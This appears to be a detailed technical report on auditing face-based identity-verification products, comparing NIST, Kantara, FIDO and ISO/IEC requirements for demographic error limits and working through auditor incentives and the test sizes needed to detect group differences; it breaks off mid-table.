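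The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise that part. 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, reports that the regulator introduced random assignment, set fees and re-checks across its audit scheme in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can influence the assignments. J-PAL gives no figures on whether auditors have continued to report honestly since.

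### What carries over to biometric testing

A laboratory picked and paid by the vendor has the same temptation to please its client as an auditor hired by the factory it inspects, but the likely misconduct is different. Gujarat's auditors often skipped the measurements, which accredited biometric laboratories are not known to do. A laboratory can favor a client in subtler ways, such as recruiting volunteers with newer phones, blaming failures on user error, or letting the vendor abandon a test that is going badly and start again. Gujarat's 80% figure is therefore a poor forecast for biometrics, even if better incentives would help there too.

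Random assignment needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while FIDO's face-verification programme had only four laboratories by October 2025. Drawing one of the four at random would still stop a vendor from choosing the most lenient. But the same vendors and laboratories would be paired repeatedly, and a conflict of interest at one laboratory would leave only three to draw from. Each laboratory would also need time to learn how a product works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is costly, so one draw could cover two or three years of tests.

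Paying auditors centrally is easy to adopt for identity verification if someone can make vendors take part. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory that did not submit an audit. A voluntary certification scheme has no such power, and a vendor that dislikes its terms can buy another certificate. A large buyer can instead press vendors to take part by refusing to buy products that have not gone through its audit.

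Re-checks used in pollution audits only partly suit identity verification. An engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later, but a second laboratory with new volunteers will get a somewhat different rejection rate by chance, so different results do not prove that either laboratory was dishonest. To avoid this problem, the second laboratory can run the same software on the stored images at the same threshold, and should get the same decisions. It can also watch recordings of the sessions, which the FIDO Alliance already requires laboratories to make when volunteers take part remotely. Both methods need the volunteers' consent and secure storage.

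The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to adopt. It worked in Gujarat because the re-checks measured almost the same thing the auditors had measured. Nobody knows a product's true rejection rate for each group, and a bonus for agreeing with another laboratory would encourage the two laboratories to copy each other's results. A buyer could instead pay for work that follows the agreed plan, and stop using a laboratory whose results others cannot reproduce.

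### The case for outsiders and the case for laboratories

Raji and colleagues want audits by outsiders who choose their own questions, as well as better conduct from contractors. They argue that journalists, academics and campaigners uncovered many of the worst faults in algorithms, and that their work led to lawsuits, recalls and redesigns. Auditors inside or close to a company tend to focus on the concerns of its customers and regulators. An identity-verification vendor's customer is the bank or agency, so these auditors may overlook the people its checks wrongly reject.

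Outsiders are also freer to publish. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people in or near the field of AI auditing, 56 of whom had worked on an audit. Of the 43 auditors asked for documentation, only four provided a link to any results, and several said client confidentiality prevented it. Half of the auditors with no contract said they always disclose their findings. Publication matters because companies can easily ignore private advice. In the survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the company did not make.

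The survey is small and mostly American, and it covers all kinds of algorithm, so its percentages are rough. It also shows that the outsiders' main weakness is access. Half of the auditors with no contract lacked access to data or technical details they needed. But so did 58% of the hired auditors, which suggests that a contract with the vendor does not guarantee access either. Only companies' internal auditors reported no such problem.

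Lack of access severely limits outsiders who test identity verification. They can recruit volunteers and watch who gets rejected, but without the similarity scores they cannot tell how close each decision was. To measure false matches, they would have to present other people's documents to a working service, which could be a crime. Companies may also threaten them. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and that the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed campaign groups. Outsiders also cannot always control how companies use their work. Clearview used a campaign group's testing method to claim that it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups".

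Unlike outsiders, an accredited laboratory can attack the liveness check, present forged documents and compare each volunteer with thousands of strangers' documents. The FIDO Alliance requires vendors to give the laboratory sole control of software-only products during the test, and vendors may not keep the volunteers' images. If the test follows a published standard, a second laboratory can repeat it, which is rarely possible with a one-off investigation.

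The auditing community is divided on how much formal credentials should count. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, respondents placed accrediting auditors and certifying AI systems among the three lowest of 13 priorities for regulation. They also split almost evenly over whether the law should define an audit. One interviewee feared that a legal definition would be too narrow, while another feared that requiring audits without clearly defining them would attract disingenuous firms. Raji and colleagues find strong support for accreditation in other industries, but want it open to public-interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics.

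The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because outsiders object mainly to the vendor's control over the questions, the money and the report, while the argument for laboratories is mainly about access and skill. A buyer can let outsiders help set the questions, give an accredited laboratory full access, and keep the vendor from choosing the laboratory. GSA nearly did this in its study, but it did not publish the vendors' names, so another agency cannot find out which product "Dingo" refers to.

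### Standards written with vendors' help

An honest laboratory is of little use if the standard is too easy, and vendors often help to write the standards. The 2025 version of the FIDO Alliance's requirements lists four editors, from Clarkson University, Amazon, FIDO and the vendor iProov. In May 2024, iProov's product became the first to earn FIDO's face-verification certificate, according to the Alliance's *Face Verification Certification launched to bring confidence to ID ecosystem* (2024). A vendor that helps to write a standard could steer the limits towards what its product already does well, or start preparing before its competitors.

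There are good replies to this objection. People who build these products know how they fail and how criminals attack them, and a standard written without them might test for outdated kinds of fraud. Vendors also did not write the requirements alone. Former editors include NIST staff, and FIDO says that governments and independent experts took part. FIDO had accredited two separate companies, Ingenium Biometrics and TÜV Informationstechnik, to run the tests, so iProov did not test its own product. Some product also had to be the first to pass. Finally, the 2025 list of editors does not prove that an iProov employee edited the April 2024 version, which introduced the face programme shortly before iProov's certification.

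FIDO also publishes its change history, so outsiders can see when a limit changes. In its older programme for sign-in devices, a 2017 draft allowed 3% false rejections and the 2020 version allowed 5%. The history does not record who wanted the change.

These replies deal well with the suspicion that the testers gave iProov an easy pass. They are less effective against concerns about the standard itself, because a separate laboratory will still apply a lenient limit or leave out an optional test. For example, FIDO introduced its evaluation of demographic differences as an option, although it advertised the certificate as covering bias. Buyers should therefore look more at what the requirements leave out than at who edited them. Standards bodies could also have vendors advise on test methods and let people who do not sell the products set the pass limits.

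### An arrangement that a buyer could adopt

Suppose that ten state agencies buy the same kind of product and decide to act together. They could run their audits as follows.

1. The agencies write the scope statement with a paid panel of researchers and representatives of people whom the checks often reject.
2. They keep a list of accredited laboratories and draw one at random for each vendor, leaving out any that has sold the vendor other services in the past three years. The assignment lasts two years.
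3. The vendor pays a fixed fee into a fund that the agencies control. The fund pays the laboratory for completed work, whatever the result.
4. The laboratory registers its test plan before it starts. The register shows every test, including those that a vendor fails or abandons.
5. A second laboratory re-runs the stored comparisons and watches a sample of the recordings. In one audit in five, drawn at random after the main test, it also repeats part of the test with new volunteers.
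6. The vendor has 30 days to correct factual mistakes. The laboratory then publishes a summary that names the vendor and gives the error rates for each group, but leaves out details that would help attackers.
7. Each agency's contract says what follows a failure: a deadline for repairs, a second test, and then the end of the contract.

Most of these steps adapt the Gujarat reforms or proposals by Raji and colleagues, who also suggest a public board to supervise auditors. When to publish defects is open to debate. The US body that inspects financial auditors keeps some defects private if the audit firm fixes them within 12 months, which gives firms a reason to act quickly. For identity checks, prompt publication seems better, because people could otherwise be rejected for a year without learning that the product was at fault. The laboratory can add a note once the vendor fixes the problem.

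Laboratories' prices for such tests are hard to find, so these figures are invented to show proportions. If the main test costs $200,000, re-running the stored comparisons and reviewing recordings might cost $20,000. A repeat with new volunteers might cost $100,000, but only one audit in five needs it, so the average is $20,000 per audit. The panel, the register and the fund might add $20,000. The total is $260,000, 30% more than the main test alone. If ten agencies share the extra $60,000, each pays $6,000.

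In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including new pollution controls, and very tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. Nobody has made a similar estimate for identity verification, where the benefits would depend on how many wrongful rejections and frauds the audits prevented. Vendors would probably pass the fee on to their customers. The fee would burden small vendors most, so the agencies might scale it to each vendor's sales.

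A small agency that buys alone cannot run a fund or a draw, but it can ask the vendor for its contract with the laboratory, the full test report and a list of earlier tests of the same product, and check them against the conditions above. If the vendor refuses, the agency can commission a smaller test from a laboratory it chooses, starting with the groups and conditions that matter most to its users.

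## What existing rules and certification schemes require

Once the agency has a laboratory, the two must agree on what counts as a pass. They could set every limit themselves, as in the example scope statement, but a vendor will find it harder to object to limits that someone else has published. NIST's identity guidelines and the FIDO Alliance's certification programme for face verification both include numerical limits for demographic groups. They take their test methods from the same international standards, but their limits differ so much that a product can pass one comfortably and fail the other.

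### NIST's limits on face matching

Organisations outside the US federal government may also adopt NIST's guidelines (Temoshok et al.). The guidelines use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A service can ignore every recommendation and still conform, so an auditor has to distinguish requirements from recommendations.

A service that compares faces must:

- have an independent body, such as an accredited laboratory, periodically test its matching and liveness algorithms, including how they perform for different demographic groups;
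- assess the technology and its effects on different groups in conditions close to those of real use, with the kinds of people and devices it expects;
- keep the false match rate at or below 1 in 10,000 and the false non-match rate at or below 1 in 100;
- ensure that performance for any group is no more than 25% worse than for the whole population;
- use one fixed threshold for everyone;
- follow ISO/IEC 19795-1, the general standard for biometric testing, and ISO/IEC 19795-10, the standard for demographic differences;
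- publish the results, or a summary that covers these limits and the groups tested.

Temoshok and colleagues set no interval for the periodic tests. They recommend, but do not require, that a service also run its own tests when its supplier updates the algorithm.

The 25% limit is a multiplier that applies to both kinds of matching error:

error rate of any group ≤ 1.25 × error rate of the whole population

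For example, if the matcher wrongly rejects 0.6% of people overall, it may reject at most 0.75% of any group. If it wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 impostors overall, it may accept at most 1 in 8,000 in any group.

Because the limit compares each group with the average, the result depends partly on whom the laboratory recruits. Suppose a matcher wrongly rejects 1.2% of people with dark skin and 0.8% of everyone else. If half the volunteers have dark skin, the overall rate is 1.0%, the limit for each group is 1.25%, and the product passes. If only a tenth of them do, the overall rate is 0.84%, the limit falls to 1.05%, and the same product fails. Recruiting extra people from small groups makes those groups' rates more precise, but it can also loosen the limit. An auditor can correct for this by weighting each group by its share of the deployer's users when calculating the overall rate.

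A relative limit is also strictest for the most accurate products. A matcher that rejects 0.1% of people overall and 0.2% of one group fails, while one that rejects 1.0% overall and 1.2% of the same group passes, although the group would be much better off with the first.

For false matches, the auditor must also decide which strangers to compare, because Temoshok and colleagues do not specify this. The DHS Rally showed that pairs of demographically similar strangers produce many more false matches than random pairs. An auditor who calculated the overall rate from random pairs and the group rates from similar pairs would therefore fail most products. A fair comparison uses similar pairs for both rates.

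The groups must cover sex, age and skin tone "when these factors affect biometric performance". Only a test can show whether they do, so the auditor has to measure all three. The list leaves out ethnicity and region of birth. This matters for false matches because some matchers confuse East Asian faces more often than European ones. A single skin-tone band can contain both groups, so its average would partly hide the difference. The guidelines also do not mention combinations of categories, so a product could pass for women and for people with dark skin and still do badly for women with dark skin.

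### NIST's rules for the other steps

Temoshok and colleagues illustrate the 25% limit only with matching errors, and they set no separate limit by group for document or liveness checks. They allow an automated document check to accept up to one forged document in ten and reject up to one genuine document in ten. The service must test the check on every type of document it accepts and publish the results, but independent testing is only recommended.

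The liveness check must accept fewer than 7% of attacks, but there is no limit on the share of real users it rejects. A service must also look for forged or manipulated images and estimate how often its detection software raises false alarms, but there is no limit on that rate either.

These gaps leave the end-to-end rejection rate almost uncontrolled. A document check that rejects 10% of genuine documents and a matcher that rejects 1% of the remaining users together turn away 10.9% of legitimate users. The liveness check could reject many more, mostly from one group, without breaking any numerical limit. The main safeguard is the duty to assess effects on different groups in realistic conditions, but this assessment has no pass mark. An auditor should ask to see it. The service must also study which steps cause difficulty for users and give its customers a summary, which a deployer can request.

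Some services compare each new applicant's face with every enrolled face to catch people who sign up under several names. The search must not wrongly match more than 1 in 1,000 applicants. A person must review any match before the service refuses the applicant, which protects people who resemble an earlier applicant. The 25% limit refers to verification, so it does not clearly cover these searches.

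The guidelines require a service to let applicants seek redress for failures at any step, delays and other difficulties. The complaints process must be easy to find and use, and the service must check whether it resolves applicants' problems. The service must also have a procedure for applicants stopped by its fraud checks. The guidelines set no deadline or minimum success rate, so a service that handles complaints slowly and rarely resolves them could still meet much of what they require.

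The rules are more specific for services that choose to offer trusted referees for unusual cases. These services must advertise the referees and re-test their ability to compare faces every year. They must also record why each applicant needed a referee, what evidence the applicant showed and what the referee decided. An auditor can use these records to count how many rejected applicants eventually passed verification. The auditor would also need demographic data to see whether the fallback route works equally well for different groups, but the guidelines do not require services to record any.

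A service may also use extra fraud controls to make up for a requirement it does not meet, provided it documents the deviation and tells its customers beforehand. An auditor should ask for the list of deviations before accepting a claim that the service conforms.

### How Kantara turns the guidelines into an assessment

NIST's guidelines do not set out an audit procedure, and as of June 2026 NIST had promised conformance criteria but not published them. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has written its own. Biometric Update's *Kantara publishes Service Assessment Criteria for Identity Assurance Framework* reports that Kantara consulted the public on a draft until January 2026 and published the final version for identity checks in March, with immediate effect. In Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*,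 a Kantara official described the criteria as turning NIST's requirements into "things an assessor can check".

Under Kantara Initiative's *Identity Assurance Framework*, Kantara-accredited assessors examine the service, and a Kantara board handles approvals. Each set of criteria comes with a "statement of criteria applicability", which lists the criteria that apply to the service. Approval can cover a full identity service or only a component, so a buyer needs to see this statement as well as the certificate. For instance, a vendor whose certificate covers only document checks has not shown that its face matcher meets the 25% limit.

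To check that limit, an assessor would need the laboratory's error rates for each group, the threshold used in the test and the threshold the service uses with customers. The assessor would then recalculate the ratios and check that the service has published its results. An assessor normally works from evidence like this instead of recruiting volunteers, so a weak laboratory test can lead to a weak assessment even if the assessor follows every criterion.

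Certification criteria may omit the guidelines' recommendations. Kantara Initiative derived its criteria for the previous revision of the guidelines only from statements containing "shall", according to its *NOTICE* (2021). If it used the same method in 2026, an assessor would not check whether a service offers trusted referees or has independent tests of its document checks. A deployer that wants either should require it in the contract.

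Existing Kantara certificates may also be based on the older revision. Biometric Update reports that these remain valid and that their holders can move to the new revision at their next three-yearly assessment or earlier. Kantara encourages the change at renewal but does not require it, so a service assessed early in 2026 might still hold a certificate based on the old revision in 2029. The 25% limit is part of the new revision, so the first thing to check on a Kantara certificate is the revision number.

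### FIDO's two levels

In FIDO's programme, a laboratory runs a scenario test with volunteers and then compares their stored images with one another to measure false accepts. Version 4.1 of the requirements dates from January 2025, and FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* still listed it as the active version in August 2026.

A vendor can seek certification at either of two levels. The limits depend on the level and on whether the product photographs the portrait on the document or reads a digital copy, for example from a passport chip.

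| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in the matching test | 25 | 100 |
| False accept rate measured by the laboratory | Below 1% | Below 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000 |
| False reject rate, photographed portrait | Below 7% | Below 7% |
| False reject rate, digital portrait | Below 7% | Below 5% |
| Attacks accepted by the system | At most 7% of any type and 4% overall | The same |

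The FIDO Alliance applies its limits on false accept and false reject rates to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval. A product with an observed false reject rate of 6.9% would fail the 7% limit, because its true rate could easily be higher.

The Level 1 limit for false accepts is 100 times as high as NIST's, and the Level 2 limit more than three times as high. These limits reflect what such small tests can show. If a laboratory compares N independent pairs of strangers and finds no false accepts, the highest true rate p compatible with that result, at 80% confidence, satisfies:

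(1 − p)^N = 0.2, so p ≈ 1.61 ÷ N

Twenty-five people form 300 different pairs, which gives a rate of 0.54%. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, which gives 0.0325%, just under the Level 2 limit. A perfect result at either level cannot demonstrate a rate as low as 1 in 10,000.

FIDO fills this gap with a "documented self-attestation", in which the vendor claims a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and submits its own test data. The laboratory checks that the vendor's report follows the rules and supports the claim, and that the claim is consistent with the laboratory's own results. With 25 people making ten transactions each, the laboratory has at most 6,000 comparisons between strangers. That is too few to confirm the vendor's claim, even if the laboratory finds no false accepts, though a single one would contradict it. A buyer who sees "1 in 10,000" beside a FIDO certificate is relying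 mainly on the vendor.

The requirements are also inconsistent about when a vendor must make this claim. The summary table and one later passage make self-attestation mandatory at both levels, but another passage makes it optional at Level 2. The detailed procedure requires testing at least 245 people to support a claim of 1 in 10,000, but its heading restricts it to FIDO's separate programme for sign-in devices. A buyer should ask for the vendor's report and check how many people were tested.

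FIDO's limits on false rejections are numerically higher than NIST's 1%, but they cover more kinds of failure. NIST's limit applies only to comparisons between two faces, while FIDO's apply to whole transactions, including those in which the system never captured a usable selfie. FIDO also tests the liveness check and the matcher together. A product that rejected many real users as suspected fakes should therefore fail FIDO's test, although it could meet NIST's numerical limits.

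FIDO Alliance leaves several causes of failure out of its tests. Volunteers must be familiar with the product and may practise first. The laboratory need not test surroundings that only make rejection more likely, such as a dim room. Photographs of documents must have at least 90 pixels between the eyes in the portrait. A separate FIDO certificate covers whether the document is genuine.

More seriously, the false reject rate leaves out people whose portraits the system cannot read. If the system cannot create a usable template from someone's document after three tries, the laboratory records a failed enrolment and recruits an extra person to make up the numbers. A product that fails to read portraits more often for some groups, as a few did in the DHS Rally, could therefore pass FIDO's test. An auditor should ask the laboratory for the number of failed enrolments in each group.

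### FIDO's optional test for differences between groups

The ordinary FIDO test sets no limit for any demographic group. A vendor can add an "evaluation of differential performance", for which the laboratory must recruit at least 245 people. The laboratory then calculates a false reject rate for each of eight groups: ages 18–30, 31–50, and 51 and over; men and women; and three bands of skin tone on the Monk scale, covering shades 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. Volunteers report their own age, gender and skin tone. The product passes if the false reject rate is below 6% in every group.

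This evaluation does not look at false accepts, so it cannot reveal whether one group is more exposed to impersonation than another.

The 6% limit is the same whatever the average rejection rate, so a product that rejected 0.5% of men and 5.5% of women would pass, although it would reject women 11 times as often. The FIDO Alliance says it chose a fixed benchmark because some groups may have only about 50 people, and simulations suggested that 6% would keep the chance of wrongly flagging a group below 5%. This makes vendors less likely to fail by chance but gives users less protection from real differences between groups.

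An advantage of the fixed limit over NIST's ratio is that it guarantees some minimum quality for every group. It can also be stricter than the ordinary certificate. Almost every volunteer belongs to one of the two gender groups, so a product that passes must have an overall rate below about 6%, while the ordinary test allows up to 7% for photographed documents.

The FIDO Alliance's publicity makes this evaluation seem more central to certification than it is. The *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* states that FIDO's programmes assess performance across skin tone, age and gender "for the first time ever", and presents this to buyers as a benefit of certification. A FIDO article about bias in biometrics calls reducing it "a key priority" of the face-verification programme, though it does explain that the test covers only false rejections and uses the 6% benchmark. Neither the FAQ nor the article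 mentions that vendors can skip the evaluation and still get a certificate.

The claim has some basis, because even the ordinary test requires a mixed group of volunteers. Each age band and each skin-tone band must make up 25% to 40% of the group, and men and women at least 40% each. A product that failed badly for a large group would probably exceed the overall limit. At Level 1, however, each skin-tone band has only seven to ten people, and the product does not have to pass for each band separately. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* gives overall error rates for listed products but no results by group. A buyer who cares about demographic differences should ask the vendor whether it took the optional evaluation and request the results for all eight groups.

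### What ISO/IEC 19795-10 leaves open

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner for electrical standards, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 19795-10 in October 2024. FIDO says its method conforms to this standard, and NIST requires testers to follow it, but the standard still allows very different tests.

According to ISO (2024), the standard covers several aspects of performance, including matching errors, how often the system fails to create a template or capture a usable image, shifts in similarity scores, and how long people take to get through. Time is easy to overlook. If older users eventually pass but need four minutes while younger users need 30 seconds, the two groups may have equal rejection rates even though more older users are likely to give up in real use.

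The standard also covers assigning people to groups, using physical measurements such as skin tone, stating statistical uncertainty and handling thresholds. According to ISO, it applies to technology, scenario and operational tests. Testers can apply it without knowing how the algorithm works, but they need to know the demographic make-up of the population of interest. The benefits agency would therefore need to establish the demographic make-up of its applicants before the laboratory recruits anyone.

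A product can conform to the standard and still treat groups differently. FIDO notes that the standard offers several ways to measure a difference, including comparing each group with a benchmark. NIST and FIDO each had to set their own limit, and products rank very differently under the two. The products in this table are invented, and for simplicity the table treats NIST's false non-match rate and FIDO's false reject rate as the same measure.

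| Product | Rejected overall | Rejected in the worst-treated group | NIST overall limit (1%) | NIST group limit (1.25 × overall) | FIDO group limit (6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 0.8% | Pass | Fail: limit is 0.5% | Pass |
| B | 2.0% | 5.8% | Fail | Fail: limit is 2.5% | Pass |
| C | 5.5% | 6.3% | Fail | Pass: limit is 6.9% | Fail |

Product A is the best choice for every group, since even its worst-treated group does better than the average user of B or C. However, it fails NIST's group limit. Product B passes FIDO's group limit, although it rejects one group almost three times as often as the average. An audit report that states only that the laboratory "tested for bias under ISO/IEC 19795-10" could describe any of the three products.

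The agency's contract should therefore specify the groups to compare, the formula for comparing them, the errors to measure and the pass mark. It should also name the 2024 edition, because ISO has had the standard marked for revision since January 2025 and a later edition may change the methods.

### What a liveness test shows about groups

Vendors often advertise that a liveness check has passed ISO/IEC 30107-3. This standard covers how to test such checks and report the results, so a pass depends on a limit set by someone else. The FIDO Alliance's programme for sign-in devices uses the standard at two levels, but lets a product accept up to 15% of attacks of any one type at one level and 7% at the other. A claim of conformity is hard to interpret unless it also names the limit and the types of attack tested.

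In FIDO's face-verification programme, for example, the laboratory recruits 15 people and makes fakes of each person's face by 14 methods, six at a basic level and eight at a harder one. Four of the harder methods must target the technology of the product under test. The laboratory presents each fake ten times, which makes 150 attacks per method and 2,100 in total. To pass, the product may accept at most 10 attacks by any one method and 84 overall.

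The test can reveal a general weakness, but it reveals little about differences between groups. The 15 volunteers must vary in age and gender, with four to six in each age band. The laboratory reports their skin tones, but the product does not have to resist attacks equally well across skin tones, ages or genders. A product could pass even if all 84 successful attacks the test allows used fakes of the same three people, as long as no single method exceeded its limit. Each person is the subject of 140 attacks, so 20% of the attacks using fakes of those three would have succeeded. Even if all three had dark skin, 15 volunteers would be too few to tell a demographic pattern from chance.

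FIDO uses its separate matching test to count the real users whom the liveness check rejects, so a report on liveness alone may omit them. Neither NIST nor FIDO sets a limit on accepted attacks for each group, although Temoshok and colleagues require independent tests of attack detection to cover performance across groups. For each group, an auditor should ask for the share of attacks that succeed against its members and the share of its real members whom the liveness check rejects.

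Injection attacks, which bypass the camera, need separate testing. FIDO requires the vendor to document its defences and the laboratory to check the documents, but version 4.1 does not require the laboratory to attempt an injection. Temoshok and colleagues require technical controls, such as detecting a virtual camera, and tests of image-analysis software on forged and genuine media. These controls could reject legitimate users, for example if the software flags compression from a cheap phone as tampering. If such phones are more common in one group, this would create a demographic differential that neither scheme's face-matching limits would catch.

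### British and European schemes

The United Kingdom has its own rules for identity providers, the Digital Identity and Attributes Trust Framework. In November 2025 the national accreditation service, UKAS, accredited Kantara to certify organisations against it. Kantara was the first body to receive this accreditation, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara Initiative seeking public comment on update to Identity Assurance Framework*. A buyer may therefore see Kantara's name on both American and British certificates, but their contents are quite different, and a British certificate is not evidence that a product meets NIST's 25% limit.

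The main technical standard for identity proofing in the European Union is ETSI TS 119 461, which sets policy and security requirements for checking the identity of people who use trust services such as electronic signatures. It is meant to make identity checks reliable enough for those services, not to show that the checks work equally well for everyone.

A deployer offered a certificate under either scheme should ask the vendor which clause limits errors for each group, which groups it covers and what the laboratory's results were. If the vendor cannot cite a numerical limit, the deployer can add one to the contract and have a laboratory test the system against it under ISO/IEC 19795-10.

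### The requirements compared

| Question | NIST guidelines | FIDO ordinary certificate | FIDO with the optional evaluation | ISO/IEC 19795-10 and 30107-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of volunteers | Not specified | 25 at Level 1, 100 at Level 2 | At least 245 | Depends on the test design |
| Limit on wrongly accepted strangers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 or 1 in 3,000 in the laboratory; 1 in 10,000 on the vendor's evidence | No additional limit | None |
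| Limit on wrongly rejected users | 1% of face comparisons | 5% or 7% of transactions | 6% of transactions in each group | None |
| Limit on differences between groups | No group more than 25% worse than the whole population | None | No limit on the gap itself | None |
| Groups | Sex, age and skin tone, where they affect performance | A mix of ages, genders and skin tones, without separate pass marks | Three age bands, two genders and three skin-tone bands | The tester chooses |
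| Errors compared between groups | False matches and false non-matches | None | False rejections only | The tester chooses |
| Limit on accepted liveness attacks | Below 7% | 7% of each type and 4% overall | The same as the ordinary certificate | None |
| Document check | May reject 10% of genuine documents and accept 10% of forgeries | Separate certificate | Separate certificate | Outside both standards |
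| Publication of test results | The service must publish at least a summary | Only the vendor may release the laboratory's report | The same as the ordinary certificate | Depends on the contract or scheme |
| Help for rejected users | A complaints route; trusted referees recommended | None required in the test rules | None required in the test rules | Outside both standards |

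## How large a test must be to find a difference between groups

Temoshok and colleagues apply their 25% limit to measured error rates, but they do not say how many people a laboratory must measure. If it measures too few, a product can pass or fail by chance. Suppose a matcher wrongly rejects 0.6% of people in every group, and a laboratory tests 1,000 people from each. The limit for a group is 0.75%, so a group fails if the matcher rejects eight or more of its members. This will happen by chance about 26% of the time. With three age bands, there is a 59% chance that at least one fails, even though the true error rate is the same for all three. A matcher whose true error rate for one group is 1.2%, twice the overall rate, still has a 9% chance of passing.

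An auditor has to work out the size of the test before recruiting anyone. The size depends mainly on how rare the error is and how small a difference the auditor wants to detect.

### Showing that false matches are rare

When a laboratory finds no false matches, FIDO calculates the highest plausible true rate at 80% confidence. The usual choice is 95%. For a clean run of n independent comparisons, the upper bound p is then:

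(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, a laboratory that finds no false matches in 300 comparisons can say with 95% confidence that the false match rate is below 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 comparisons with no false matches. If it finds one false match, it needs about 47,000 comparisons, and if it finds three, about 78,000.

A product has to be much better than the limit to pass such a test reliably. If its true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 comparisons without a false match. If its true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

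Comparing 245 people with one another gives 29,890 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 244 of them. One man with a blurred portrait that resembles many faces could cause a dozen false matches, and a laboratory that happens not to recruit anyone like him may find none. The laboratory can form only 122 pairs that have nobody in common, and if none of those produces a false match, the result shows only that the false-match rate is below about 2.5%. The full set of pairs is equivalent to somewhere between 122 and 29,890 independent comparisons, depending on how far false matches cluster on particular people.

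The FIDO Alliance accounts for clustering by bootstrapping, the resampling method used in the GSA study. A person who causes many false matches appears several times in some of the new samples and not at all in others, which widens the margin of error. Bootstrapping doesn't help when the test finds no false matches, because every new sample also has none. In that case the laboratory uses a version of the rule of three that treats all pairs as independent, so a result with no false matches is weaker evidence than it appears.

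Measuring a false match rate for each group requires a much larger test. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs. Even if every pair were independent, finding no false matches would rule out only rates above about 1 in 400. More selfies of the same 50 people add little information, so the auditor needs more people, which in practice means using a large collection of stored photographs.

### Telling 0.6% from 0.75%

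False rejections are more common than false matches, but each volunteer provides only one independent observation. In an example from Temoshok and colleagues, the overall false non-match rate is 0.6% and no group may exceed 0.75%. To tell those two rates apart, the auditor first chooses what chance of error to accept. A common choice is a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a group whose true rate is 0.6%, and an 80% chance, called the test's power, of flagging a group whose true rate is 0.75%.

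If the auditor already knows the overall rate p₀ precisely, and the group's true rate is p₁, the number of people needed from the group is:

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.006 and p₁ = 0.0075, the top of the fraction is about 0.0399 and the bottom is 0.00000225, so n is about 17,700.

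Usually the auditor does not know the overall rate in advance and has to compare two samples, both subject to chance. The number needed in each is then:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

This gives about 36,800 people in each sample. The GSA study, with 3,991 people in total, did not come close.

Both formulas divide by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference the auditor wants to detect roughly quadruples the required test size. Common errors are also easier to compare than rare ones.

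| Comparison rate | Group's true rate | People needed from the group if the comparison rate is already known | People needed in each of two samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.75% | 17,700 | 36,800 |
| 0.6% | 1.2% | 1,300 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 950 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 13% | 670 | 1,400 |

The last row applies to the benefits agency in the example scope statement, which fails a product if any group's rejection rate is more than 3 percentage points above the average. If the average is about 10%, the agency needs roughly 670 people in each group. Five ethnic groups of 670 make 3,350 people, slightly fewer than GSA recruited, and the same people count towards the age, sex and skin-tone groups. An end-to-end test of this kind is expensive but feasible. Using volunteers to test whether the matcher alone meets the 25% limit is not feasible.

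By the same formula, distinguishing a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 8,000 takes about 1.07 million independent comparisons. Staging that many impostor attempts would be impractical, but 1,460 people form that many pairs, and a technology test on stored photographs can use far more people.

These calculations treat a product as fair unless the test shows otherwise. This favors vendors, because a smaller test is less likely to find a difference. A vendor could test 40 people from each group, find "no statistically significant difference" and advertise the result. An auditor can instead require evidence that the group's rate is below the limit of 0.75%. If the true rate is 0.6%, the same as everyone else's, the vendor needs to test about 19,000 people from the group to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below the limit. If the true rate is 0.7%, the vendor needs to test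 about 180,000.

A sensible compromise is to allow three results: pass, fail and unclear. For example, the agency's other limit allows a product to reject at most 10% of any group. If it rejects 24 of 300 people, the measured rate is 8%, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is 10.6%, so the result is unclear. If it rejects 48 of 600, the measured rate is the same, but the upper end is 9.8%, so the product passes. It fails only if the lower end is above 10%. The contract should say beforehand how many extra people the laboratory may recruit after an unclear result. Otherwise a vendor could keep paying for more volunteers until the product passed by chance.

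### FIDO's test with about 50 people in a group

FIDO's optional evaluation is an example of a realistically sized test. Each volunteer makes ten transactions, so 50 volunteers make 500. The false reject rate must be below 6% in each group.

The wording leaves it unclear how to apply the 6% limit. The FIDO Alliance tells laboratories to use the same method as for the ordinary false reject rate, which it judges by the upper end of an 80% interval. But according to a note, the 6% already includes an allowance for chance, so the measured rate itself probably has to be below 6%. If so, a group of 50 passes with 29 rejections out of 500 and fails with 30.

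The group's chance of passing depends on how similar the results of each person's ten attempts are. If the results are independent, the laboratory has 500 separate observations. At the other extreme, the product either always accepts or always rejects each person, so the laboratory has only 50, and the group passes if the product rejects no more than two people.

| True rejection rate in the group | Chance of passing if attempts are independent | Chance of passing if each person's attempts all end the same way |
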